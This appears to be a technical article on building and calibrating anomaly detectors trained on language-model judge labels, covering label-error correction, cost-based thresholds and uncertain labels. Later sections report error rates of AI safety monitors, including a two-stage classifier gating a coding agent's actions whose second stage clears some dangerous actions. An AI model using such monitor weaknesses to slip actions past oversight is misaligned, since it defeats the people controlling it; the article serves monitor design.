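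Merad and colleagues tried this with a judge that over-flagged heavily, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It judged conversations from R-Judge, a safety benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents, and flagged 65.5% as unsafe, while human experts flagged 52.5%. The averages and the agreement statistic in GLIDE's *Case Study* imply 97 over-flags among 269 safe conversations and 23 misses among 297 unsafe ones. In 1,000 simulated audits with 100 human labels each, the corrected intervals contained the true rate as often as they should. Without the judge, intervals that narrow would have required 143 to 157 human labels, so its verdicts saved about 50 labels, a modest gain. Using the verdicts alone would have overestimated the unsafe rate by 13 percentage points.

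### When error rates differ between groups

The Rogan–Gladen formula holds for any stream if the developer knows that stream's own r and f. It fails when the developer applies average error rates to groups whose rates differ. Suppose 8% of short runs and 8% of long runs are anomalous, and a judge with full recall wrongly flags 5% of normal short runs and 25% of normal long ones. It flags 12.6% of all short runs and 31% of all long ones. Correcting both with an average false-alarm rate of 15% gives a prevalence of −3% for short runs and 19% for long ones, which widens the false gap between the groups.

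Yue and Vance found the same effect in the news comments. With each level of reply depth, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's. The usual correction for such a trend is to divide it by r − f, which is about 0.46 for Haiku. This turned the rise into 2.02 points per level, because the division also more than doubled the part of the trend that came from Haiku's uneven errors.

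To see how general this was, Yue and Vance simulated the correction with 2,000 human validation labels for 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and pattern. It helped where the errors were mostly unrelated to a comment's place in the conversation. But in 56% of the combinations where the correction was possible, it moved the estimate further from the truth. The corrected 95% intervals usually missed the true value, with a median coverage of 0%. These estimates were trends and risk ratios, which compare groups, so the result doesn't settle whether the correction works for a single overall prevalence. It does suggest that adding validation labels doesn't fix the estimate when the formula assumes the wrong kind of error.

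Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report a more favorable result in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs, then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. The judges erred mostly by accepting invalid feedback, and most caught less than 25% of it. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge has the same two error rates whichever model it judges. They estimated those rates and each model's share of valid feedback from the judgments for all 196 judge-model pairs, using human labels for some models to anchor the estimates. The largest error in the estimated shares was 15.8 percentage points without human labels and 1.2 points with labels for five models.

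Human labels existed for only six models, so calibrating on five left one to test. The "largest" error is the error on that one model, averaged over the possible choices of test model. The six models were also similar, with between 86.5% and 95.4% of their feedback valid. Guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The correction still halves that error, but it required about 5,000 human labels, far more than the audits discussed here.

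### Over-flags that score above real anomalies

A threshold can't remove over-flags that score above the anomalies the developer wants to keep. A detector that has learned to treat a harmless kind of case as anomalous may produce many of these.

Haiku wrongly flagged non-toxic comments more often when they used the word "you" or a related form. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. The word itself accounts for part of the difference. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28% to 20%.

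Stricter cuts did not remove the pattern. At its own cut, Haiku flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 4.1 times as often as those with none. With the 0-to-100 rating and a cut that flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, the ratio was 5.1. There were far fewer over-flags in total, but they were more concentrated on comments that address someone. The rating also used a different definition of toxicity, so the cut may not explain the whole change. Yue and Vance did not train a detector on the judges' labels, but a detector that can count the word "you" could easily learn this pattern, since the judge flags about half of the non-toxic comments that use the word most.

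An audit can reveal this if someone reads the normal runs that the detector flagged. In the 400-run example, suppose that the agent admits it couldn't check its answer in 15 of the 26 normal runs above the threshold of 0.5. If a retrained detector stopped flagging those 15 and changed nothing else, precision would rise from 54% to 73% and recall would stay at 94%. The developer could also get at least that precision by raising the threshold, but would have to raise it to 0.8, which would lower recall to 69%.

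To fix this, the developer has to correct the training labels and retrain the detector. The developer can have people relabel the runs of that kind, or give the judge a clearer criterion and have it label everything again. A clearer criterion greatly reduced over-flags in the Helsinki audit, but it doesn't always work. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, the false rise in toxicity with reply depth grew by 0.26 points per level. Giving Haiku eight examples with human labels improved its overall agreement with the crowd but also made the false rise larger. A new prompt therefore needs a new audit of the same kind of case. The retrained detector also needs a new threshold, because its scores will be different.

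Software can help find wrong labels, but it tends to miss mistakes that a model has learned to reproduce. Chibane and colleagues also found that, without calibration, these tools marked labels from the smaller classes as suspect disproportionately often. In a collection of text messages with about 10% spam, the five labels that one tool ranked as most suspect were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, its top five included two spam messages that had been wrongly labeled legitimate. A developer who automatically deleted the most suspect labels from an anomaly dataset could lose many of the real anomalies.

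### When the stream changes

A threshold chosen in one month may not suit the next. Even if anomalous and normal runs each look the same as before, precision at a given cut falls when anomalies become rarer, while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. In the 400-run example, precision at the cut of 0.5 would drop from 54% to 21% if prevalence fell from 8% to 2%.

Calibrated probabilities need an adjustment too. The developer multiplies the odds of an anomaly, p(x)/(1 − p(x)), by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. When prevalence falls from 8% to 2%, that ratio is about 0.23, so a calibrated probability of 50% becomes 19%. The algebra is the same as for training sets with discarded normal runs, and the adjustment needs no new labels if the new prevalence is known.

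The true share of anomalous runs is usually unknown, and the flag rate alone can't determine it. If the detector starts to flag more runs, anomalies may have become more common, or a software update may have introduced harmless messages that look suspicious. The Rogan–Gladen formula would treat both as a rise in prevalence, so fresh human labels are needed to tell them apart. According to Merad and colleagues, the assumption that users of these methods break most often is that the labeled sample matches the current data, typically because the labels are older than the data they are meant to correct.

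If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. To address this, GLIDE includes a monitor based on *confidence sequences*, which are intervals wide enough to stay valid however often someone checks them. The monitor needs about 50 human labels per batch. It averages over the whole history, so it reacts slowly to a change that follows a long stable period. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging over a recent window instead.

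## Choosing the direction of label error on purpose

A developer who knows how often a detector misses anomalies and raises false alarms still has to decide which error to tolerate. Many let the judge flag too much because they want high recall. That can be reasonable, depending on how much harm each error does, but some other ways to favor recall are easier to reverse.

### The cost of each error

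Let C_F be the extra cost of flagging a normal case instead of passing it, and C_M the extra cost of passing an anomaly instead of flagging it. For a case with anomaly probability p, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F and passing has an expected cost of pC_M. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p ≥ C_F / (C_F + C_M)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives this derivation, summarizing earlier work by Elkan and others. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2, whether the developer measures cost in dollars or hours.

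Suppose a detector sends flagged runs to people, each review costs $5, and a missed anomaly costs $200. A false alarm costs $5, and a miss costs $195 more than a correct flag, because catching the anomaly also takes a $5 review. Flagging a run is worthwhile when its probability of being anomalous exceeds 5/(5 + 195), or 2.5%. If reviewers recognize only 80% of the anomalies they read, a flag prevents less damage on average, and this threshold rises to 3.1%.

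It is easy to forget that correct flags also cost money. Elkan found a similar error in a well-known credit dataset, which lists a cost for refusing a good applicant but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Treating correct flags as free hardly matters when a miss costs $200, but if a miss cost $8, it would lower the threshold from the correct 62.5% to 38%.

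Now suppose the detector blocks actions outright, and a wrongly blocked action costs $50 in lost work. A correct block costs nothing, so the threshold is 50/250, or 20%.

These thresholds apply to calibrated probabilities. With raw scores, a developer can pick the cheapest cut on labeled data instead, and scikit-learn, a widely used software library, includes a tool for this. For the 400 audited runs in the previous section, the totals are:

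| Flag runs that score at least | Misses | False alarms | Total cost with human review | Total cost with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | $3,680 | $3,700 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | $2,140 | $2,300 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 12 | $1,195 | $1,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 26 | $680 | $1,700 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 48 | $595 | $2,600 |

Review costs least at a cut of 0.3, and blocking costs least at 0.7. This matches the cost rule, since 18% of the runs that score from 0.5 up to 0.7 are anomalies, which is enough to justify a review but just short of the 20% needed for a block. The difference between $1,600 and $1,700 depends on three anomalies, so a second audit could easily reverse it.

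Blocking can sometimes use a threshold no higher than the one for review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The agent stops for human help after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If a retry costs 50 cents and a miss costs $200, the threshold is about 0.25%. False alarms would be far more expensive if each block ended the session. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent.

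### Four places to put a preference for recall

The developer can build a preference for recall into the judge's instructions, the treatment of doubtful labels, the training weights or the final threshold. All four can make the detector flag more, but they differ in how much work it takes to reverse them:

| Where | What the developer does | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | Tells the judge to flag when in doubt | Run the judge on every case again |
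| Doubtful labels | Counts them as anomalous | Retrain, if the data still show which labels were doubtful |
| Training weights | Gives "anomalous" labels extra weight | Correct the scores with a formula, or retrain |
| Threshold | Flags at a lower score | Change one number |

The judge's instructions are also the least predictable of the four, because rewording them slightly can change both error rates, as the Helsinki audit found. Training weights have a known effect. Ling and Sheng explain that giving every "anomalous" label a weight of C_M/C_F lets a detector keep a threshold of 0.5 and still follow the cost rule. This weighting shifts the scores in the same way as discarding normal runs, so the same formula can undo the shift.

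No such formula can recover how suspicious a judge was from a yes-or-no label. Suppose a judge would grade one kind of run 2 out of 5 for suspicion and another kind 5 out of 5, but must flag anything graded 2 or higher. The judge labels both kinds "anomalous", so a detector that recognizes them will score both near 1, and no threshold will separate them. If the developer had stored the grades, raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 would take one line of code and a new training run.

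*From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads login records and returns a grade from 0 to 5, a confidence score, the behavior that influenced the grade and a short rationale. A separate program then converts the grade to "normal" or "anomalous", and the pipeline stores the model's outputs along with this verdict. A developer could use them to count which reasons recur among the over-flags, and so find systematic errors sooner. A model's stated confidence isn't a probability, though, until someone has checked it against human labels.

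Preferences for flagging also compound when they are applied at several stages. Suppose a developer with the 4-to-1 costs weights the anomalies by four and lowers the threshold to 0.2. Either step alone would be correct, but together they flag every case with a probability above 5.9%. If the judge was also told to flag when in doubt, the effective threshold would be lower still, by an unknown amount. It is safer to ask the judge for its best estimate and account for the costs only in the threshold.

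### Keeping rare anomalies among the doubtful cases

However, if the labels mark a rare type of anomaly as normal, the detector learns to give it a low score, and a threshold low enough to catch it will also flag a great many harmless cases. This is a good reason to consider over-flagging in the labels themselves.

Suppose a judge is unsure about 100 runs and people would call 30 of them anomalous. Labeling all 100 "normal" turns those 30 anomalies into examples of normal behavior. Labeling them all "anomalous" keeps the 30 but adds 70 harmless runs to the anomalous class, which can badly dilute it if it is small. The better choice depends largely on how many of the doubtful runs are real anomalies.

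An early experiment with chest X-rays found that this varies even within one dataset. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, collected 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. A rule-based program read the radiologists' reports and marked each finding as present, absent or uncertain. The researchers then trained the same kind of image classifier on several treatments of the uncertain labels and tested it on 200 studies labeled by three radiologists. The scores are AUCs:

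| Finding | Uncertain in training set | Ignored | Counted as absent | Counted as present | Kept as a third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.928 |
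| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.936 |

Only two differences were statistically significant. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as present scored higher than counting them as absent. For cardiomegaly, treating uncertain labels as a third class scored higher than ignoring them. Counting uncertain labels as present gave the lowest score for consolidation, but with 200 test studies that could be chance.

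Irvin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Reports often describe a finding as "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the program marks both as uncertain. The radiologists who labeled the test images often settled such cases as atelectasis, so the same phrase could produce mostly correct labels for one finding and mostly wrong labels for the other. Many of the uncertain cardiomegaly cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement", and a classifier that never trains on borderline hearts will probably judge them poorly.

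In the GreenRFM experiment on radiology reports, by contrast, counting every uncertain finding as present did more harm than counting it as absent. Neither result supports over-flagging as a general rule.

Later researchers mostly stopped treating uncertain labels as a plain yes or no. *A two-step explainable approach for COVID-19 computer-aided diagnosis from chest x-ray images* (2021) gave them a value of 0.5. Compared with a baseline that ignored uncertain labels, AUC rose by one to three points on four of the five findings and fell by one point on cardiomegaly. *More Than Positive and Negative* (2024), which described the problem as still open, counted uncertain labels as positive but reduced the influence of those that were probably negative. *Rep-GLS* (2025) used seven levels of uncertainty to set how strongly each label counted.

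Fractional labels work because the usual training losses pull a detector's score toward the average label among cases it can't tell apart. A label of 0.3 on each of the 100 doubtful runs gives the same average as 30 "anomalous" labels and 70 "normal" ones, which is how people would have labeled them. The developer needs an audit to find the 0.3, and needs a separate value for each kind of doubtful case if the kinds differ a lot.

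Counting doubtful cases as positive or negative can also change how readily a detector flags while barely changing how well it ranks cases. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, had people label conversations with language models, and about 13% of the labels were "needs caution". The researchers fine-tuned the same safety model twice, counting these cases as unsafe for a "defensive" version and as safe for a "permissive" one. On their own test set, both versions had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941, but F1 was 0.85 for the defensive version and 0.76 for the permissive one. On a test set from OpenAI, the areas were again almost equal, but the permissive version had the better F1, 0.77 against 0.68. Moving the threshold could probably have produced much of the F1 difference on either test set. The model already ranked cases well before this training, with an area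 of 0.930 on the researchers' test set, so labels might matter more to a detector trained from scratch.

NVIDIA later chose the defensive version to block prompts for its video generator, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). After a false alarm, the user gets an error message instead of a video.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to leave the choice to the user. The team trained pairs of models on mixes with extra safe or extra unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair flagged more readily. Where the two disagreed about a case, it got the label "controversial". The final detector learned all three labels, and its users decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict) or safe (loose). These are F1 scores on three sets of prompts:

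| Test set | Trained on two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The better of the two settings beat the two-label detector on nine of 14 tests, tied on two and lost on three. This comparison favors the three-label version because only its better result on each test counts. The two-label detector might have gained as much from a new threshold, which the team did not try. But a fixed preference can lower scores for some users. Those with Aegis's standards would lose more than 15 points under the loose setting, and those with ToxicChat's would lose almost as many under the strict one.

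### Relying on a later reviewer

Another argument for over-flagging is that a later reviewer can remove the excess flags, but never sees the cases that weren't flagged. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content on topics such as biology and self-harm, which a slower reasoning model then reviews.

Anthropic has published error rates for a similar design in auto mode. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to "err on the side of blocking". It wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage reasons about each flagged action, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%.

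If 100 of 10,000 actions (1%) were dangerous, the first stage would flag about 93 of them, along with 842 harmless actions. After the second stage, 83 dangerous and 40 harmless actions would still be flagged. The second stage would therefore remove 95% of the false alarms, but it would also clear about ten dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The miss rates come from only 52 real actions, although misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8% after the first stage to 5.7% after the second.

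Both stages are prompted language models, so these results concern a detector that flags too much, not one trained on labels that flag too much. A developer whose detector outputs scores can get a high-recall first stage by lowering the threshold for flagging, without changing any labels.

Human reviewers can also tire. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see and stop paying close attention over time. Most requests may well deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later reported fewer harmful actions under auto mode than under manual approval. That comparison used sessions that a safety system had flagged and a model had graded, so it may not hold for all sessions.

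The cost rule counts every extra review as $5, but reviewers also have limited time. Suppose the detector from the 400-run audit screens 10,000 runs a day. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag about 1,400, but the reviewers can read only 700. If they pick 700 of the flagged runs at random, they will find about 47% of the anomalies. If the developer raises the threshold to 0.8, the detector flags about 700 runs and the reviewers find 69%. Once review time runs out, recall depends on how well the detector ranks runs, because over-flags that score above real anomalies can displace them from review.

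Systematic over-flags use up reviewers' time every day. In the theoretical example, the detector has learned to flag a harmless kind of run that makes up 80 in every thousand. At 10,000 runs a day and $5 per review, clearing these flags would cost $4,000 a day. But the reviewers' verdicts are also gold labels. After a hundred such reviews, which cost $500, the developer would know that this kind of run is mostly harmless and could relabel it and retrain the detector. A reviewer makes over-flagging affordable mainly if the developer uses the verdicts to correct the labels and retrain.

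### Using only the verdicts that are reliable

A developer can also train on only one kind of verdict from a judge and discard the other. A judge that flags every uncertain case tends to give reliable "normal" labels. In the original thousand-run example, all of these labels are correct.

The security company Sophos used a language model's "benign" verdicts in this way to train a classifier of malicious command lines, which are typed instructions to a computer. According to the abstract of its 2025 Black Hat talk, *Anomaly Detection Betrayed Us, so We Gave It a New Job*, the method reduced the classifier's false alarms by supplying a variety of harmless commands, and it did not depend on finding malicious ones.

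Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, give the details. Ordinary training sets contain mostly common, simple harmless commands, so a classifier tends to mistake rare and complicated ones for attacks. Three statistical methods picked out unusual commands from about 50 million distinct ones a day. After a program had removed near-duplicates, OpenAI's o3-mini labeled each remaining command benign or malicious. Analysts checked a full week of these commands and found that nearly 100% of the "benign" labels were correct. Gelman and Bergeron then added the benign commands to two existing training sets. The scores are AUCs on commands that experts had labeled, drawn partly from real incidents:

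| Source of the existing labels | Existing labels only | Benign commands added from all data | Benign commands added from a daily sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, sandbox tests, customer cases and telemetry | 0.614 | 0.894 | 0.806 |
| Rules only | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.708 |

The gain is large for one training set and modest for the other. The version that needs less compute, which sampled 4 million commands a day, produced no gain for the rule-based set. On another test, with commands from the three weeks after training, every version scored above 0.997, so the benefit seems to come from harder cases.

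The benign labels could have high precision even if the judge were poor at spotting attacks. If one unusual command in 200 were malicious, a judge that called everything benign would be right 99.5% of the time. Precision still matters here because it limits how many attacks enter the training set as harmless examples. Gelman and Bergeron did not report results from adding randomly chosen benign commands, so some of the gain may come from having more benign commands. They also did not report a false-alarm rate or recall at a fixed threshold.

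Harmless cases that the judge wrongly flags never enter the training set as normal examples, so a detector trained this way may go on flagging them. The developer still needs people to label some of those cases, and needs another source of real anomalies.

### A decision procedure

The developer can choose a treatment for doubtful cases with the cost rule and a small audit:

1. Have the judge grade every case, store the grades, and mark the middle grades as doubtful.
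2. Calculate the cost threshold. If reviewers can't read everything above it, use the anomaly probability at which the flags fit their time instead. With room for 700 runs a day in the example above, this is somewhere between 45% and 67%.
3. Have people label about 100 randomly chosen doubtful cases, and find the share they call anomalous. Do this separately for any kind of case that makes up much of the doubtful group.
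4. If training accepts fractional labels, use that share as the label and leave the costs to the detector's threshold. If it needs yes-or-no labels, compare the share with the cost threshold:

| Measured share of anomalies among doubtful cases | Treatment | Example, if people call 30 of 100 anomalous (95% interval 21% to 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interval above the cost threshold | Count them as anomalous (over-flag) | Human review, threshold 2.5% |
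| Whole interval below the cost threshold | Count them as normal (under-flag) | Blocking, where a false alarm costs as much as a miss, threshold 50% |
| Interval includes the cost threshold | Drop them, or label more cases | Blocking, where a false alarm costs half as much as a miss, threshold 33% |

5. Before dropping doubtful cases, count the clear anomalies of each type. If a type has only a handful, have people label its doubtful cases one by one, because dropping them could remove most of what the detector can learn about that type.
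6. Train one detector with the chosen treatment and one with the doubtful cases dropped. Set each detector's threshold on one set of gold labels, then compare their total costs on another. If over-flagging has diluted the anomalies too much, its detector will cost more here, and the developer should use the other one.
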